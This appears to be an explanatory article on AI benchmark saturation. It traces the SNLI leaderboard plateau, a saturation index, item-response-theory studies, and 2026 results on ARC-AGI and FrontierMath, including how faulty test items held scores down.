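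For a single benchmark, α = 1 is easier to defend because it uses the real number of test pairs. But it ignores that all the models were scored on the same pairs, so a paired significance test can detect smaller differences. It also leaves out the variation between training runs, which makes differences between designs harder to establish. The three published scores for ESIM (88.0%, 87.0% and 86.7%) have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. Combined with the sampling error of 0.33 points, that gives each score an uncertainty of about 0.76 points, equal to the sampling error of a 1,850-pair test. This corresponds to α ≈ 0.82, for which S is 0.22 in late 2016, 0.92 in mid-2018 and 0.05 in 2021.

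This is a rough estimate from three scores by three groups, but it is the most plausible explanation of the four dates. The top models' scores were within noise of each other in mid-2018, but not before or after.

### Stagnation in 2018

A high S doesn't show that a benchmark has reached its ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the leading model is always at the ceiling. In their results, the mathematics test MATH-500 has an S of 0.92, the same as SNLI in late 2016 with α = 0.5. The top five models on MATH-500 score between 98.2% and 99.2%, which leaves almost no room for improvement, while HIM still got more than one in nine SNLI pairs wrong. Akhtar and colleagues also give LiveBench, a regularly updated test, an S of 0.99, although its top scores are only about 79%. They describe this as stagnation.

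Distinguishing saturation from stagnation requires an estimate of the ceiling from outside the leaderboard. In 2018 the only such estimate was the human score of 87.7%, which suggested that SNLI was saturated. But in 2019 RoBERTa made 36% fewer errors than DRCN, and labels collected in 2020 put the ceiling near 96%. The 2018 plateau was therefore stagnation, but a researcher at the time could only have guessed this.

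It is harder to say whether SNLI is saturated today. The best scores are within a few points of the estimated ceiling, but there is no current top five to compare.

### What sixty benchmarks have in common

Akhtar and colleagues calculated S, with α = 0.5, for 60 text benchmarks between 1 and 114 months old. Saturation was high or very high on 29 of them, including 14 where it was very high. They then looked for properties associated with saturation, such as age, size, language and who wrote the questions.

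Saturation was modestly more common among older benchmarks, rising from 42.9% of those less than two years old to 54.5% of those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant by itself. Age mattered more consistently in a regression that included all the properties. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers gradually fit their models to a test that stays the same. Citations and appearances in developers' reports explained little after adjusting for age.

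The other consistent predictor in the regression was the number of test items, and benchmarks with more items were less saturated. This effect is partly built into the index, because a larger n makes SE smaller and so lowers S even if the scores don't change. The effect would be better evidence for large test sets if the researchers had also found it in the raw gaps between scores.

Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Crowdsourced benchmarks like SNLI had higher saturation rates, but they were also older. Akhtar and colleagues give ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests, as an example of an expert-written benchmark that had stayed unsaturated. That example was soon outdated, as by November 2026 ten models had each scored 98.5% on the first version of ARC-AGI.

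Hiding the test answers made no measurable difference to saturation, which Akhtar and colleagues take as evidence that secrecy doesn't prevent it. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the comparison could easily miss a real effect. Even if scores converge just as fast on a hidden test set, hiding it still stops people from choosing models by their test scores.

The selection of benchmarks limits the study too. Those taken from developers' reports had to appear in at least five reports from 2022 to 2025, which left out most tests that developers had already abandoned, including SNLI. Many of the others were probably abandoned because they were saturated. If so, the study understates how common saturation is among older benchmarks. The scores came from public leaderboards, which are often out of date or use different test setups. Because each benchmark was measured at only one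 point in time, the study can show that age and saturation are correlated, but not that one causes the other.

### Which pairs separate the models

The index uses only total scores. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, looks at each question separately. It assumes that a person or model with ability θ answers an item correctly with probability

p(θ) = c + (1 − c)/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

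Here b is the item's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply the probability of a correct answer rises around that difficulty. The parameter c is the chance that a very weak test-taker guesses the item correctly. A program estimates all the abilities and item parameters together from a table of right and wrong answers.

The slope of this curve at the best model's ability shows how much an item can reveal about a slightly better model. In a made-up example, the best model has θ = 2, and two items both have a = 2 and c = 1/3. If an item's difficulty is −1, the model gets it right 99.8% of the time, and raising θ by 0.1 adds only 0.03 percentage points. If the difficulty is 2, the model gets it right 67% of the time, and the same improvement adds about 3.3 points, so one item of this kind reveals about as much as a hundred of the first.

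Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016), in *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, applied the method to SNLI before the plateau began. They picked 180 pairs on which at least four of the five original annotators had agreed, and collected nearly 1,000 usable labels for each. They then removed pairs that fitted the item response model badly or whose curves were too flat to separate people of different ability. For example, they removed the premise "Man in uniform waiting on a wall" with the hypothesis "Near a wall, a man in uniform is waiting", and kept the premise "A person is shoveling snow" with the hypothesis "It rained today", a contradiction.

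Both pairs had unanimous labels, and each counts the same towards accuracy. Lalor and colleagues found that a system with high accuracy doesn't always get a high ability score, because the score depends on which pairs it gets right. They fitted the curves to people's answers, so the pairs that separate people may not be the ones that separate models.

Vania, Htut and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory*, used models' answers instead. They trained 18 pretrained Transformers on each of 29 datasets and saved each model at five stages of training, for 90 sets of answers per dataset. Including weak and half-trained models made it easier to estimate the curves. They calculated the slope of each test item's curve at the ability of the strongest model, ALBERT-XXL, and compared the datasets by the 75th percentile of these slopes.

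SNLI and MultiNLI had some of the lowest slopes, and Vania and colleagues concluded that both were largely saturated. Their items were also among the easiest. Quoref, HellaSwag and MC-TACO, which asks about times and durations, had the most room to separate strong models. To check that the results didn't depend on the newest models, Vania and colleagues repeated the analysis without the four strongest, and the new slopes had a correlation of 0.955 with the original ones.

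The slopes can be consistent with the index for 2021, which is near 0 with α = 1, because the slopes show how much an average pair contributes, while the index with α = 1 also depends on the number of pairs. A large enough test can separate models even if only a small share of its pairs are informative. If only 5% of SNLI's test pairs separated the leading models, that would still be about 490 pairs.

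Saturation also depends on which models are being compared. Madaan and colleagues found that SNLI clearly separated smaller from larger language models that had not been fine-tuned on it. They also tested versions of a 70-billion-parameter model saved at intervals during its training. Accuracy mostly rose from one version to the next, with a rank correlation of 0.64 between accuracy and training time. For an 8-billion-parameter model the correlation was only 0.05, because its accuracy never rose above chance. A test can therefore be too easy for fine-tuned models and too hard for a small untuned one, but still informative for a large untuned one.

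### What a flat leaderboard can mean

A flat leaderboard alone doesn't show whether models have stopped improving, have solved the task, or differ in ways the test no longer measures.

If models have stopped improving, their scores should also be flat on other tests, including ones with plenty of room left. But during the SNLI plateau, DIIN was clearly ahead of ESIM on MultiNLI while only tying with it on SNLI. Even flat scores on several tests would only show that current methods had stopped producing gains, since pretraining raised scores on all of these tests within two years.

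Researchers can conclude that a task is solved only if models also score near an independently estimated ceiling and do about as well as people on new examples of the same task. The SNLI models of 2018 met neither requirement. They were about seven points below the later estimate of the ceiling, and every model that Glockner and colleagues tested did worse than people on the pairs with a single changed word. Even for SNLI in 2021, Vania and colleagues say only that the skills behind a saturated test are either largely solved, as far as they can be, or not properly isolated by the test, for example because of annotation artifacts.

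To show that a test no longer measures the difference between models, one first has to show that the gaps in their scores are within the noise, using paired comparisons and repeated training runs. Models with equal scores may simply be equally good, so one also needs a second test on which they differ. ESIM and KIM, for example, had nearly equal scores on SNLI but very different scores on Glockner and colleagues' pairs. The best reading of the 2018 leaderboard is that SNLI no longer measured small differences between models, though its scores still clearly reflected the much larger improvement from pretraining.

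### ARC-AGI in 2026

The same questions apply to current benchmarks, whose scores rise much faster. In the ARC-AGI tests, a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzles. *Results*, the leaderboard run by the organiser, ARC Prize, shows that entries tied on one test can score very differently on another. Ten entries have exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so R is 0 and S is 1 for every value of α. The ARC-AGI-3 scores listed for these entries range from 35% to 100%. Different test setups may explain some of that spread, but hardly all of it.

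ARC-AGI-2 is close to the same state. In December 2025 the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified scored 37.6%. By 20 November 2026 the best score was 95.8%, from OpenAI's GPT-6.2, and the top five scores were within two points of each other.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with small interactive games that come without instructions. At first, its scores were bunched at the bottom. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for one model and 0.18% for the other. Scores that close together would produce a high S, even though people can solve all the games. This extreme stagnation ended within six months.

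ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the standard setup, which lets it carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. It scored 99.9% with a setup that also preserves its hidden reasoning between steps. The five best scores on the leaderboard are now between 97.5% and 100%. The same model can therefore saturate ARC-AGI-3 with one setup and still have room to improve with the other. ARC Prize also says that saturating the test doesn't prove general intelligence, since its games have fixed rules and goals, unlike most of the real world.

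### Faulty questions and FrontierMath

Errors in a test can hold scores down while models improve. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, many of the tasks that models often failed had automatic checks that rejected working solutions. A plateau on such a test can look like a limit of the models even though faulty checks are part of the cause.

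FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, had errors on a larger scale. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released a corrected version in June, and *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the final share with errors as 42%. In Tier 4, the hardest part, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed seven, leaving 43. If all 19 faulty problems had wrong reference answers, a perfect solver would have scored at most 62% on the original 50. The real limit was probably higher, since some errors may not have affected the answer.

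Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* documents one earlier case in detail, a misstated sample problem that several models had answered correctly as written. The problem was an illustration and did not count towards the main scores, but it shows how an error can cause a correct solution to be marked wrong.

After the correction, models soon solved almost all of Tier 4. The best score had been about 5% at its launch in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026, solving 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated because, across all attempts by all models, AI had solved every problem at least once.

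That standard differs from Akhtar and colleagues'. The same article reports 90.2% for Claude Fable 5 and 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the leading models were still well apart. Tier 4 was in the opposite position to SNLI in 2018, with a top score near the ceiling but clear gaps between the scores below it.

A combination of tests can still rank models when some of the tests are saturated. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that Epoch AI's index of overall capability put GPT-6 Astra at 166, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led Astra 167 to 164.

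Near-perfect scores on Tier 4 also don't mean that AI can solve every problem in mathematics. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models 68 problems that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. A solution had to be a complete proof or disproof in the proof-checking language Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.
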